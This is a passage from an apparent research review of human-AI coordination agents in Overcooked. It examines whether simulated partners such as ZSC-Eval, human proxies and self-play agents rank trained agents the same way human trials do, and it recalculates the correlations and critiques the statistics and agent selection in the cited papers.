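The clone-trained agent may have won because its training was more varied, rather than because its partner resembled people. Clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one takes an agent into many more situations. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely. Population-based training should also expose agents to more variety, and it didn't help. Planners work out a new plan each time, so they can cope with any situation, but they still did badly with the proxy. The researchers also found that the two clones predicted people's moves in the human trial much better than the self-play and population-trained agents did, which fits the view that resemblance to people matters.

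Later work gives the alternative more support. Gessler and colleagues kept agents in self-play but started their training games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The agents' average score with one another rose from 59 to 140 on Counter Circuit and from 96 to 198 on Coordination Ring. Those partners were programs. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to one the 2019 paper had proposed and tested the resulting agent with 80 people. They trained it through self-play on a huge number of randomly generated kitchens. On two of the original layouts, which it had never seen, it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained on those layouts.

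If variety is what counts, a simulated partner may be able to rank agents correctly without acting like a person, as long as it puts them in the kinds of unfamiliar situations that people would. Three members of the 2019 team helped develop a test based on this idea, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). It uses short scenes, each with one obviously sensible response. In one, the partner stops moving and the agent should take over its work. In another, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup and should step aside. None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the scenes.

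Training from more varied starting situations raised the share of these scenes that agents passed but lowered their average score in ordinary simulated games, so the two tests could rank agents differently. Knott and colleagues had first tried to measure robustness with human partners, but people's play varied so much that learning more than a little would have required a huge sample.

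## The ZSC-Eval partners checked against 145 players

ZSC-Eval tests agents with simulated partners made without records of human play. A cloned proxy copies how particular people played, whereas a ZSC-Eval partner has an invented preference, such as a dislike of fetching dishes. Wang and colleagues built the toolkit and also ran a trial with 145 people. They published the ranks of five agents in that trial next to the same agents' ranks when tested with three kinds of simulated partner.

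### Building the partners

To make a partner, Wang and colleagues list events that can happen in the kitchen and give each one a weight. The partner's reward at each step is

partner's reward = game reward + sum of (weight × event),

where an event counts as 1 if it happened at that step and 0 if it didn't. For taking an onion or a dish from its dispenser, the weight is −20, 0 or 10. For putting an ingredient in a pot it is −20, 0, 3 or 10, and for standing still it is −0.1, 0 or 0.1. A partner with a weight of −20 on dishes loses as much by fetching one as it gains from the soup. At most three weights can differ from zero, which keeps out very odd preferences. The game reward stays in the sum to discourage sabotage.

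For each set of weights, two policies then train together, one to maximize the partner's reward and the other to maximize the ordinary game reward. Training is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing alone. The second policy is then roughly the best response to the first. Wang and colleagues produced up to 194 candidate partners this way, after discarding any that could not complete a single delivery with their best response.

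Many of the candidates play alike. If most of them avoided dishes, an agent that happened to fetch a lot of dishes would look like a good partner in general. Wang and colleagues therefore pick a small subset whose best responses differ as much as possible. They count how often each event happens in an average game of each best response, which gives a list of numbers. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For two lists a and b, the determinant of the similarity matrix is

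(a·a) × (b·b) − (a·b)².

Suppose one best response puts six onions in pots per game and fetches no dishes, a second puts in five onions and fetches one dish, and a third fetches six dishes and touches no onions. The determinant is 36 × 26 − 30² = 36 for the first and second, and 36 × 36 − 0² = 1,296 for the first and third, so the method would choose the first and third. The determinant is zero if one list is a multiple of the other. The same idea works for larger subsets, but there are too many to try them all, so the program samples subsets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. As written, the formula also gives larger determinants for larger counts, so it tends to favour partners whose best responses do more of these actions.

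The method compares best responses because partners can act differently and still need the same help. For example, a partner that stands in a corner and one that wanders about both leave all the cooking to the agent. Finally, Wang and colleagues add an earlier, less skilled version of each chosen partner. A best response scores about half as much with the earlier version. This gives 20 test partners on most layouts.

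*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives a theoretical argument for describing people by their rewards. It proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of a Nash equilibrium. But the proof covers only players who don't adapt to their partner, and the reward it needs may be far more complicated than three weighted events. In ZSC-Eval, moving around and using the counters always have a weight of zero. No partner gets a reward for going clockwise around Coordination Ring, for example, although Carroll and colleagues saw people there collide with agents that kept to one direction. Partners may still pick up such habits in training, but the method doesn't ensure it. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues added a warning that researchers must design the events by hand and can hardly list everything that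 matters.

The method is still in use. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses the determinant rule to choose 12 test partners from 60 candidates per layout, in a version of Overcooked where players see only part of the kitchen.

### Scoring against the best response

For each partner, ZSC-Eval divides the tested agent's score by the score of the best response, a policy trained specially for that partner. Wang and colleagues call this ratio Best Response Proximity, or BR-Prox. A value of 1 means that the agent did as well as the best response.

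This can change the order of the agents. Suppose the best response scores 200 with a skilled partner and 40 with a clumsy one. Agent A scores 150 with the skilled partner and 20 with the clumsy one, while agent B scores 130 and 40. Both average 85 points. But A reaches 75% and 50% of the best response's scores, an average of 0.625, while B reaches 65% and 100%, an average of 0.825. Raw averages give more weight to partners with whom high scores are possible, and BR-Prox removes that extra weight. It is an open question which of the two better predicts an average human-team score, because trials with people normally use raw points.

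To combine the partners, Wang and colleagues drop the highest and lowest quarter of the results and average the rest. This keeps outliers from distorting the average, but it also means that an agent gets the same score whether it fails completely or just does poorly with its worst quarter of partners, a difference that people who play like those partners would notice. Each agent plays 50 games with each partner, and they repeat this for five training runs, which makes 5,000 games per method on a typical layout.

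Measured by BR-Prox, agents were further from the best response with the more skilled half of the partners, and training with a larger population helped less with those partners. A test with mostly unskilled partners could therefore give different results from one with experts.

### The trial and the published ranks

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept valid data from 145. The players were 18 to 35 years old, and 70 of them had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each person played one game of about a minute with each of seven agents on Coordination Ring and again on Counter Circuit. The layouts and agents came in random order, and players could identify the agents only by hat colour. Each agent played about 145 games with people on each layout, compared with about 20 in the 2019 trial.

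The seven agents included a self-play agent and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). The other five came from newer methods, which Wang and colleagues reimplemented:

- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) follows the two stages of FCP but rewards the first-stage partners for being varied.
- Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) also trains a varied population, using a measure of how much whole games differ.
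- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, adds partners with preferences of their own.
- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE) grows its population over many generations, guided by which agents cooperate badly with one another.
- Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T) uses no population. Its training partner mixes the agent's own policy with random moves.

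The published table ranks five of the seven. Its "self-play partners" are separately trained agents that take the person's place, so they differ from the self-play agent in the last column.

| Layout | Partner in the test | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
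| | Self-play partners | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Self-play partners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The human ranks appear to come from team scores, since the paper treats the players' own rankings separately. On Coordination Ring, every kind of simulated partner gives the same winner as people. On Counter Circuit, only the ZSC-Eval partners do. MEP, which came third with people, wins with the proxy, and COLE, which came fourth, wins with the self-play partners. The table has no scores, so it doesn't show how many points a developer would have lost by choosing MEP or COLE.

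### Taking out the self-play agent

Wang and colleagues conclude from these ranks that ZSC-Eval comes closest to human evaluation. But the self-play agent is last in every row. Its last place was easy to predict, since it also came last in 22 of the 27 comparisons in ZSC-Eval's wider Overcooked benchmark. The first column of figures below gives the published Spearman correlations with the human order. The other two are recalculated from the same ranks, first without the self-play agent and then without HSP.

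| Layout | Partner in the test | All five agents | Without self-play agent | Without HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | Self-play partners | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval partners | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play partners | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.40 |

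Without the self-play agent, the self-play partners' correlation with the human ranking on Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.80, so they rank the remaining four agents in nearly the reverse order. A developer would have done better to choose among those four at random than to use these partners. The proxy's correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.20. This weak result is consistent with Carroll and colleagues' warning that their clones were poor models of people on this layout.

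The ZSC-Eval partners' rankings closely match the human ones. Four agents make six pairs per layout, and across both layouts the ZSC-Eval partners order 11 of the 12 pairs as people did, compared with 8 for the proxy and 5 for the self-play partners. A simulator that always put the self-play agent last and ordered the other four at random on each layout would match the human ranks as closely as the ZSC-Eval partners did only about 1% of the time, measured by total squared rank difference. It would match them as closely as the proxy did about 15% of the time.

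This is decent evidence that ZSC-Eval ranks these agents better than chance, but weaker evidence that it beats the proxy. On Coordination Ring, the two give identical ranks. On Counter Circuit, they differ only in the order of the top three agents. The ZSC-Eval partners rank them HSP, FCP, MEP, as people do, and the proxy ranks them in reverse. With only three agents, a match could easily be luck.

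A table of ranks doesn't show how far apart those three agents scored with people. If single games had a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 145 games would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a gap of 20 points would be clear and a gap of 3 would not. Wang and colleagues found that the methods barely differed in simulation on the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts, and a human trial on those layouts might have produced mostly near-ties.

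### The two missing agents

The published ranks omit TrajeDi and E3T, although people played with both. The preprint gives no reason, and the NeurIPS version lists the same five agents. However, its appendix charts how often each of the seven agents came first, second and so on with people, so human results exist for the missing two. The wider benchmark also includes both agents' results with ZSC-Eval partners.

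Adding two more agents could change the Spearman correlation substantially. If people had ranked one of them first and the other last on Counter Circuit, and the ZSC-Eval partners had done the opposite, the correlation would drop from 1.00 to −0.29. An error that large is unlikely, but a perfect correlation on five agents does not rule out a much lower one on the full set.

E3T would probably have been easy to rank, because it came fifth or sixth in 19 of the 27 benchmark comparisons. TrajeDi would have been a harder test, because it most often came fourth but took every rank from first to last at least once. Wang and colleagues may have left E3T out of the table because they ran it without the part that models its partner and so didn't consider it a full version of the method. But they simplified COLE too and kept it in the table. The simplest remedy would be to publish the average human-team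 scores of all seven agents with their standard errors.

### Training partners that resemble the test partners

HSP trains with partners that closely resemble ZSC-Eval's test partners. Like ZSC-Eval, it samples weights for game events, trains a partner and a best response for each set of weights, and keeps a varied selection. It then trains the final agent with a mixture of these biased partners and partners from MEP. Wang and colleagues write that HSP builds its training population "analogously" to their test population. ZSC-Eval differs mainly in restricting the weights more tightly and selecting partners using a determinant computed from their best responses.

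The instructions that Wang and colleagues published with their code describe how to train biased partners for the test, but list no separate step for training HSP's biased partners. The HSP steps start with setting the number of biased agents, followed by training the final HSP agent. This suggests that both sets of partners come from the same pool of candidates, though HSP may not have trained with the same partners that later tested it.

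An agent with this advantage should rank too high in simulation. On Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval partners rank HSP second, while people ranked it third. But the proxy also ranks HSP second, and HSP never trained with human data. On Counter Circuit, people ranked HSP first, so any bias in its favour would have led to the correct rank.

With HSP left out as a partial check, the ZSC-Eval partners match the human order exactly on both layouts, so their agreement with people doesn't depend on HSP. But much of their lead over the proxy does depend on it. On Counter Circuit, the proxy gets three pairs wrong that the ZSC-Eval partners get right, and two of those pairs involve HSP. Without HSP, the values are 1.00 for the ZSC-Eval partners and 0.80 for the proxy, because the proxy swaps FCP and MEP.

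A more favourable explanation is that HSP may rank high with both people and ZSC-Eval partners because it learned to deal with preferences, which people also have. Two layouts are too few to separate this from the effect of familiar test partners. To separate them, researchers could train HSP with preferences about some events, such as handling onions, and build the test partners from preferences about others, such as handling dishes. If HSP's rank then fell in simulation but not with people, the overlap between training and test preferences would have contributed to its original rank.

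Overlap also affects other simulated partners. FCP and MEP train with populations of self-play agents. Wang and colleagues compared several populations made by MEP with different random starts, settings and network designs, and found that they all learned similar behaviour. A freshly trained self-play partner may therefore behave much like the partners an agent trained with. HSP, which had also practised with more unusual partners, came fourth with self-play partners on both layouts, although people ranked it third and first. Testing agents with one another has a related problem, because some of the partners may come from an agent's own training population. If researchers remove those partners, the agents no longer all face the same test.

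The risk is greater when a new method uses ZSC-Eval's recipe for both training and testing. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to copy the best responses to a set of biased partners, then used the determinant rule to select test partners from the same initial pool. They describe the test partners as unseen, so the agent could not have memorized them individually, but it had still trained with similar ones. MEP, one of the comparison methods, had not. A lead over MEP in that test could therefore reflect better adaptation, training partners more like the test partners, or both.

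A human proxy avoids this overlap if none of the tested agents trained on human games. Researchers still use such proxies alongside human trials. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, tests seven methods with a cloned proxy and with 40 people on all five original layouts.

### The players' own rankings

After each game, players in the ZSC-Eval trial dragged the agent's picture into a ranking, and they confirmed the full order at the end of each layout. Wang and colleagues report that these rankings were generally consistent with the scores, but they give no correlation. Their evidence is two charts showing how often each agent took each place, one based on scores and the other on the players' rankings.

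Two such charts can look the same even if players' preferences don't match their own scores. Suppose half the players score higher with agent X but prefer Y, and the other half score higher with Y but prefer X. Both charts would show each agent in first place half the time, even though no player would prefer the agent they scored higher with. Wang and colleagues recorded every player's scores and rankings, so they could check this with a participant-level correlation.

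The instructions also made the players' ranking more likely to match the ranking by score. Players were told to rank the agents "according to their performance", and the question on the ranking page was about "the agents' cooperation ability". They could see the current score during play and could earn an extra 5 yuan on a layout by reaching 160 points with any agent. Someone who enjoyed playing with a slow but considerate agent still had good reason to rank it low. The players' rankings are therefore better evidence of which agents seemed effective than of which ones people would choose to play with again. The published comparison with simulated partners doesn't use these rankings, so ZSC-Eval's correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 apply only to the order by score.

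## New Overcooked agents tested on simulated partners and on people

Most human trials in Overcooked come from papers that introduce a new way to train agents. The researchers compare the new agent with older ones using simulated partners, then repeat part of the comparison with people. The new agent nearly always comes first in both tests. The researchers report much less about how the agents it beats rank against each other, and that ranking is the harder test of a simulator.

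### Four new methods and their trials

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent like the one in the 2019 study, and an agent from population play, in which 32 agents train with one another. Each agent played with a human proxy, 60 self-play agents of varying skill, and five untrained agents. FCP delivered the most soups with all three kinds of simulated partner on every layout, averaging 10.6 per game with the proxy and 8.6 with the untrained agents. The clone-trained agent also scored higher than the self-play agent when playing with the proxy.

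The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games across the five layouts. FCP came first again, and the clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent. In the published test statistics, which give a rough idea of the gaps, FCP led the clone-trained agent by 7.8 standard errors, the population-play agent by 8.2 and the self-play agent by 12.3, so the clone-trained and population-play agents were practically level. On individual layouts, FCP led less consistently with people than in simulation, and on some it was about level with the next agent.

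After every second game, people said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred FCP to each of the other agents, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although the two scored almost the same with people. A simulated score could have predicted that preference only if it had separated the two agents more clearly than their scores with people did.

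*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduced GAMMA, which produces training partners with a generative model. The model learns to compress a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a partner's style, and to turn any 16 numbers back into a partner. New random numbers therefore produce partners that were not in the recordings. The researchers built versions of GAMMA from three populations of simulated agents, made with FCP, MEP and CoMeDi (a method that trains partners whose habits clash), and another version from human games. A further version, GAMMA-HA, learns from simulated games first and then concentrates on the range of styles found in human games.

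Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The paper's appendix also includes an earlier set of human results for six of the same methods.

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter | Counter Circuit, earlier | Multi-strategy Counter, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA-HA | 91.1 | 93.1 | – | – |
| MEP with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 | – | – |
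| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 | – | – |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 | 77.8 | 32.3 |
| Clone-trained with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 95.7 |
| FCP with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 | 69.6 | 32.0 |
| Clone-trained | 53.5 | 85.3 | 61.8 | 97.7 |
| FCP | 26.2 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 44.2 |

The simulated scores appear only in charts, so they give no exact order to compare with this one. According to the text, adding GAMMA to FCP, MEP or CoMeDi never lowered the score with a human proxy on any layout. The same was true in all six matching comparisons with people, although MEP's gain on Counter Circuit was small enough to be due to chance.

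Tests with the proxy missed one large difference. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA did no better than the clone-trained agent when paired with the proxy, but with people it led that agent by 38 points, and an earlier version of GAMMA-HA led by 21. The researchers had expected tests with the proxy to overstate how well the clone-trained agent performed. GAMMA-HA did score higher than the clone-trained agent with simulated self-play partners that were new to both.

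People's ratings mostly followed the scores, with two exceptions. They rated CoMeDi highly on Counter Circuit, although its score ranked seventh of nine. On Multi-strategy Counter, they rated the clone-trained agent higher with GAMMA than without, although it scored 8 points less with GAMMA.

The human rankings in the table can also be compared with each other, which is rarely possible. For the six methods in both sets of results, the earlier and later rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 on each layout. Shared participants would raise that figure, but the paper doesn't state whether there were any. Between layouts, the rankings of the nine agents correlate at only 0.58, largely because the clone-trained agent comes eighth on one and third on the other. A simulator that matches the human ranking exactly on one layout could therefore mislead a developer about the ranking on another.

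*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* introduced GOAT, a method that uses GAMMA's model and adds an adversary to pick the 16 numbers. The adversary is rewarded for choosing partners that do well with a copy of themselves but badly with the agent in training. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, the adversary's reward is 60. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with either, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it.

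When paired with a human proxy, GOAT scored clearly higher than FCP, CoMeDi, MEP and MEP with GAMMA on both layouts from the GAMMA trial. Forty people then played with these five agents and a clone-trained agent that the researchers hadn't tested with the proxy. On Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT beat the previous best method by 38%. On Counter Circuit, it scored about the same with people as MEP and MEP with GAMMA, despite its lead over both with the proxy. The researchers suggest that all three agents were close to the best possible score there. That is doubtful, because GAMMA-HA had averaged 10 to 15 points more than MEP and MEP with GAMMA on that layout. People rated GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents.

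The significance tests in this trial can't be right as published. The p-value for GOAT against CoMeDi on Multi-strategy Counter is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Each person played six games, one with each agent, so no agent played more than 40 games. With 40 games per agent, the means would have to differ by about 1,700 standard errors for a t-test to produce that value. The test presumably treated several measurements from each game as independent.

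The GAMMA trial seems to have the same problem. If a soup earned the usual 20 points, FCP's average of 26.24 over 80 games would have a standard error of at least 1.04, but the paper gives 0.96. The averages in both trials may still be sound. GOAT's tie on Counter Circuit is also believable, because even an oversensitive test found no difference.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* introduces Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), the most recent of the four methods. CECP follows FCP's two stages but trains both the partners and the final agent on a stream of randomly generated kitchens. The agent also learns to predict how the kitchen will look one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

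CECP ranked first with human proxies and in cross-play with separately trained CECP agents. Cross-play scores are not fully comparable between methods, because a method whose agents are all easy to work with gets easier partners.

The 73 people in the human trial played 200-step games on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had the highest average score of the six agents. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way. The scores of the other five appear only in charts. In simulation, CECP also did best on 100 newly generated kitchens, where the agents trained on a single layout mostly failed. Nobody tested the agents with people on those kitchens.

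### The published orders side by side

The table also includes CooT, the method in which an agent copies best responses to partners with invented preferences, because its paper gives the full ranking of agents both with simulated partners and with people.

| New method | People and layouts | Simulated partners | Simulated order | Order by human-team score | Human ratings | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
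| FCP | 114 people, five layouts | Human proxy, self-play agents, untrained agents | With the proxy: FCP first, clone-trained above self-play, population play unplaced | FCP; clone-trained and population play level; self-play | FCP first, clone-trained above population play | 0.8 or 1 |
| GAMMA | 80 people, two layouts | Human proxy, some self-play agents | Charts only | Complete, in the table of nine agents | Mostly follow scores | Simulated order missing |
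| GOAT | 40 people, two layouts | Human proxy | GOAT first, the rest in charts | GOAT first on one layout and level with two others on the other | Charts only | Both orders incomplete |
| CECP | 73 people, two layouts | Agents of the same method, human proxy | CECP first, the rest in charts | CECP first, the rest in charts | CECP best on three questions | Both orders incomplete |
| CooT | 36 people, one layout | Partners with invented preferences | HSP, MEP, CooT, imitation agent | CooT, MEP, imitation agent, HSP | CooT, MEP, HSP, imitation agent | −0.4 |

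The two values for FCP depend on where the population-play agent ranked in simulation. If it ranked third, the simulated and human orders match exactly, provided the clone-trained agent is counted as slightly ahead of it with people. If it ranked second or fourth, the correlation is 0.8. A random order of four agents would give a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

For CooT, Wang and colleagues had each of 36 people play eight games in a row with every agent on Coordination Ring.

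| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Human-team score | Rating for collaboration (average) | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Imitation agent | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

A developer who chose HSP because it led in simulation would have had an agent that scored 23 points below the best one with people, twice the average loss from a random pick. But HSP's lead in simulation was under 3 points, and its score varied by about 10 between training runs, so there was little reason to prefer it. Treating the top three agents in simulation as tied changes the correlation between the simulated and human rankings from −0.4 to 0.26. More seriously, CooT led by more than 10 points with people, and this lead did not appear in simulation on the same layout. CooT came first in simulation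 only when scores were averaged over five layouts, four of which people never played.

The imitation agent came a respectable third by score but last by rating.

### Two methods that changed places

FCP beat the clone-trained agent in the 2021 trial but lost to it in the GAMMA trial. Differences in layout can't fully explain the reversal, because both trials included Counter Circuit. On that layout, FCP did at least as well as every rival in 2021, but scored half as much as the clone-trained agent in the GAMMA trial.

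| | 2021 trial | GAMMA trial |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in FCP's training | 96 (32 agents at three stages) | 24 (8 agents at three stages) |
| FCP's training steps | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Clone-trained agent's training steps | 1 billion | 150 million |
| Recorded human games for the clones | 5 per layout | 15 for Counter Circuit, 38 shorter ones for Multi-strategy Counter |
| Game with people | 300 steps in one minute | One minute |
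| People | 114, recruited online | 80, recruited online |
| Clone-trained agent compared with FCP | Behind on average over five layouts | Ahead by 27 and 51 points |

The smaller population probably accounts for only part of the change. When Strouse and colleagues cut FCP's population from 32 agents to 8, its proxy score fell from 10.6 to 9.1 soups, a drop of far less than half. The shorter training may matter more, and the clone-trained agent had more human games to draw on. The code also differed throughout, from the learning algorithm to how the agent saw the kitchen. No experiment with people has varied these factors one at a time.

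GOAT's trial supports the same conclusion as GAMMA's. Judging by the published p-values, FCP trailed GOAT by more than the clone-trained agent did on both layouts. This adds little independent support, because GOAT's code was adapted from GAMMA's and several of its researchers had worked on GAMMA.

A method's name is therefore not enough to identify an agent. A simulator that ranks FCP above clone-trained agents would have been correct for the 2021 agents but not for the 2024 ones. A fair test of a simulator has to pair the same trained networks with both simulated and human partners. The GAMMA paper reports the proxy results for FCP and the clone-trained agent in separate charts, so it isn't clear whether its proxy would have predicted the reversal.

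### How authors choose the agents people meet

Because researchers usually know the simulated results when they choose agents for a human trial, a simulator can seem to predict human results better than it does. Suppose 100 teams each compare a new method with four older ones, and the simulated results are unrelated to the human ones. About 20 of the new methods will come first in simulation by luck, and about 4 of those will also come first with people. If only those four teams publish, the same method will come first in simulation and with people in every published paper.

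Real publishing is less extreme than that, and GOAT's paper did report its tie on Counter Circuit. But researchers can favour a new method in several ordinary ways without meaning to:

- They can tune it with the same partners that later rank it. Strouse and colleagues tried six population sizes for FCP, from 4 to 128, and settled on 32 from the scores with their human proxy.
- They can tune it more than its rivals. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* chose its own method's settings separately for each environment but followed the official implementations of the older methods.
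- They can test people where the simulated lead is largest. GAMMA's biggest gains with the proxy came on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, the two layouts its researchers chose for the human trial because they were the most complex.

Choosing which agents to test or report can also hide cases where simulation predicts human results correctly. The earlier GAMMA results include a version of GAMMA-HA that retrained the whole generative model on human games. It had the best human-team score on Counter Circuit, at 92, but only 34 on Multi-strategy Counter, where it had also done poorly in simulation. The researchers later fixed the training and left this version out of the main results, so the main table no longer shows a failure that simulation had predicted. The CECP researchers tested self-play, a weak agent, in simulation but not with people, which similarly removed an easy comparison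 that simulation would probably have predicted correctly.

A method's results can look very different in someone else's trial. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 130 people each compare their method, COLE, with one randomly chosen rival, and people generally preferred COLE. In the ZSC-Eval trial, COLE came fourth of five by score on both layouts. The first trial measured preferences, while ZSC-Eval ranked scores. The first trial also provides little evidence about how the rivals compare with one another, because every comparison included COLE.

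The order of the losing agents is less prone to these problems, since researchers have little reason to care which rival comes second, but there is little evidence about it. The 2021 proxy correctly ranked the clone-trained agent above self-play. Simulated partners ranked CooT's three rivals HSP, MEP, then the imitation agent, while people's scores ranked them MEP, the imitation agent, then HSP, a rank correlation of −0.5.

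### Four agents from other groups

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four agents developed by others: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. They recruited 36 students, 5 for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The layouts were Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where making soup takes both cooks. Each agent played with the students, a copy of itself and a human proxy. On Counter Circuit, it also played with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the central counter for its partner to use.

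| Layout | Partner | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP | Spearman with people | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | People | 76.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 22.6 | | |
| | Human proxy | 100 | 140 | 160 | 100 | −0.11 | 35.1 |
| | Own copy | 120 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 0.63 | 0 or 35.1 |
| | Scripted cook | 36.0 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 26.2 |
| Forced Coordination | People | 56.9 | 44.1 | 60.6 | 35.3 | | |
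| | Human proxy | 200 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| | Own copy | 200 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 0.40 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are recalculated from the published scores, with tied agents sharing the average of their ranks. A random pick would lose 28.7 points on Counter Circuit and 11.3 on Forced Coordination. On Counter Circuit, the agent that scores best with the proxy is therefore a worse choice than a random pick, and without FCP, the proxy ranking of the other three agents is the reverse of the human ranking. Rankings from self-play scores and from the crude scripted cook were both closer to the human ranking.

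These simulated rankings may be based on very few distinct games. All 16 average scores with the proxy and with copies are exact multiples of 20, the value of one soup. Averages over many varied games would rarely all be multiples of 20, so the researchers either ran very few games or ran agents that repeated the same game each time. One extra soup could change several ranks.

The human order is also uncertain. In the ZSC-Eval trial, the same four methods ranked in the order HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE on Counter Circuit. That order has a correlation of −0.8 with the one here, so a simulator that matched one trial would have matched the other badly. About two thirds of the students had never played Overcooked, compared with about half of the ZSC-Eval players, and the two trials may have used different networks.

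### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues mainly aimed to measure cooperation separately from the score. They describe each action in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that lists the facts that must be true before the action and the facts it changes. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates a condition that the second needs. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other then picks it up.

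An interdependence counts as constructive if it passes two tests. First, the object must end up in the finished task, as an onion does when it goes into a soup that the team serves. Second, the object must not go round in a loop, so the giver can't get it back in the same state and the receiver can't have held it in that state before. Without the second test, two cooks who passed an onion back and forth would appear to be cooperating very well.

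On Forced Coordination, game scores and constructive interdependencies had a Pearson correlation of 0.81. On Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19.

| Agent, with people | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 76.2 | 1.89 |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 50.0 | 0.92 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41.1 | 1.38 |
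| FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 22.6 | 0.97 |

The close match on Forced Coordination is mostly arithmetic, so the handover count adds practically no information beyond the score on this layout. Each soup earns 20 points and needs three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter between the cooks. There should therefore be four handovers for every 20 points, or one for every 5. Dividing the four scores by 5 gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the measured counts.

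On Counter Circuit, the agents that helped people score most were not the ones that exchanged most with them for each soup. Teams with COLE served 3.8 soups on average, which took more than 11 onions, but made fewer than two constructive handovers, or 0.50 per soup. Teams with FCP, which scored lowest, made 0.86 per soup.

A team can score points without cooperating in two ways. Both cooks can work separately, each fetching onions and filling pots, so that the score is the sum of two solo efforts. Or one cook can do nearly everything. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Biswas and colleagues describe a person who completes the whole task while the agent stays out of the way. That team scores the same as one that shares the work and makes as many soups. Agents with the same score can also differ in how much they cooperate. When each was paired with a copy of itself on Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP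 both scored 120, but COLE's pairs made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's made 1.8.

Training encourages agents to carry onions themselves rather than pass them. Passing an onion saves time only if the partner picks it up, and early in training the partner rarely does. Carrying onions earns a reliable reward, so an agent may settle on it before discovering that passing is faster. The agent would then have no practice responding when a person offers help. On Counter Circuit, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, compared with 37% to 41% on Forced Coordination. With the scripted cook, HSP and FCP ignored every handover and scored zero.

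The measure may overcount offers because it treats any onion on the counter as a possible handover, including one that a person put down to free their hands. It also misses useful cooperation that involves no shared object, such as two cooks taking one pot each and keeping out of each other's way. The study reports no ratings, so it doesn't establish whether people liked the agents that accepted more of their onions.

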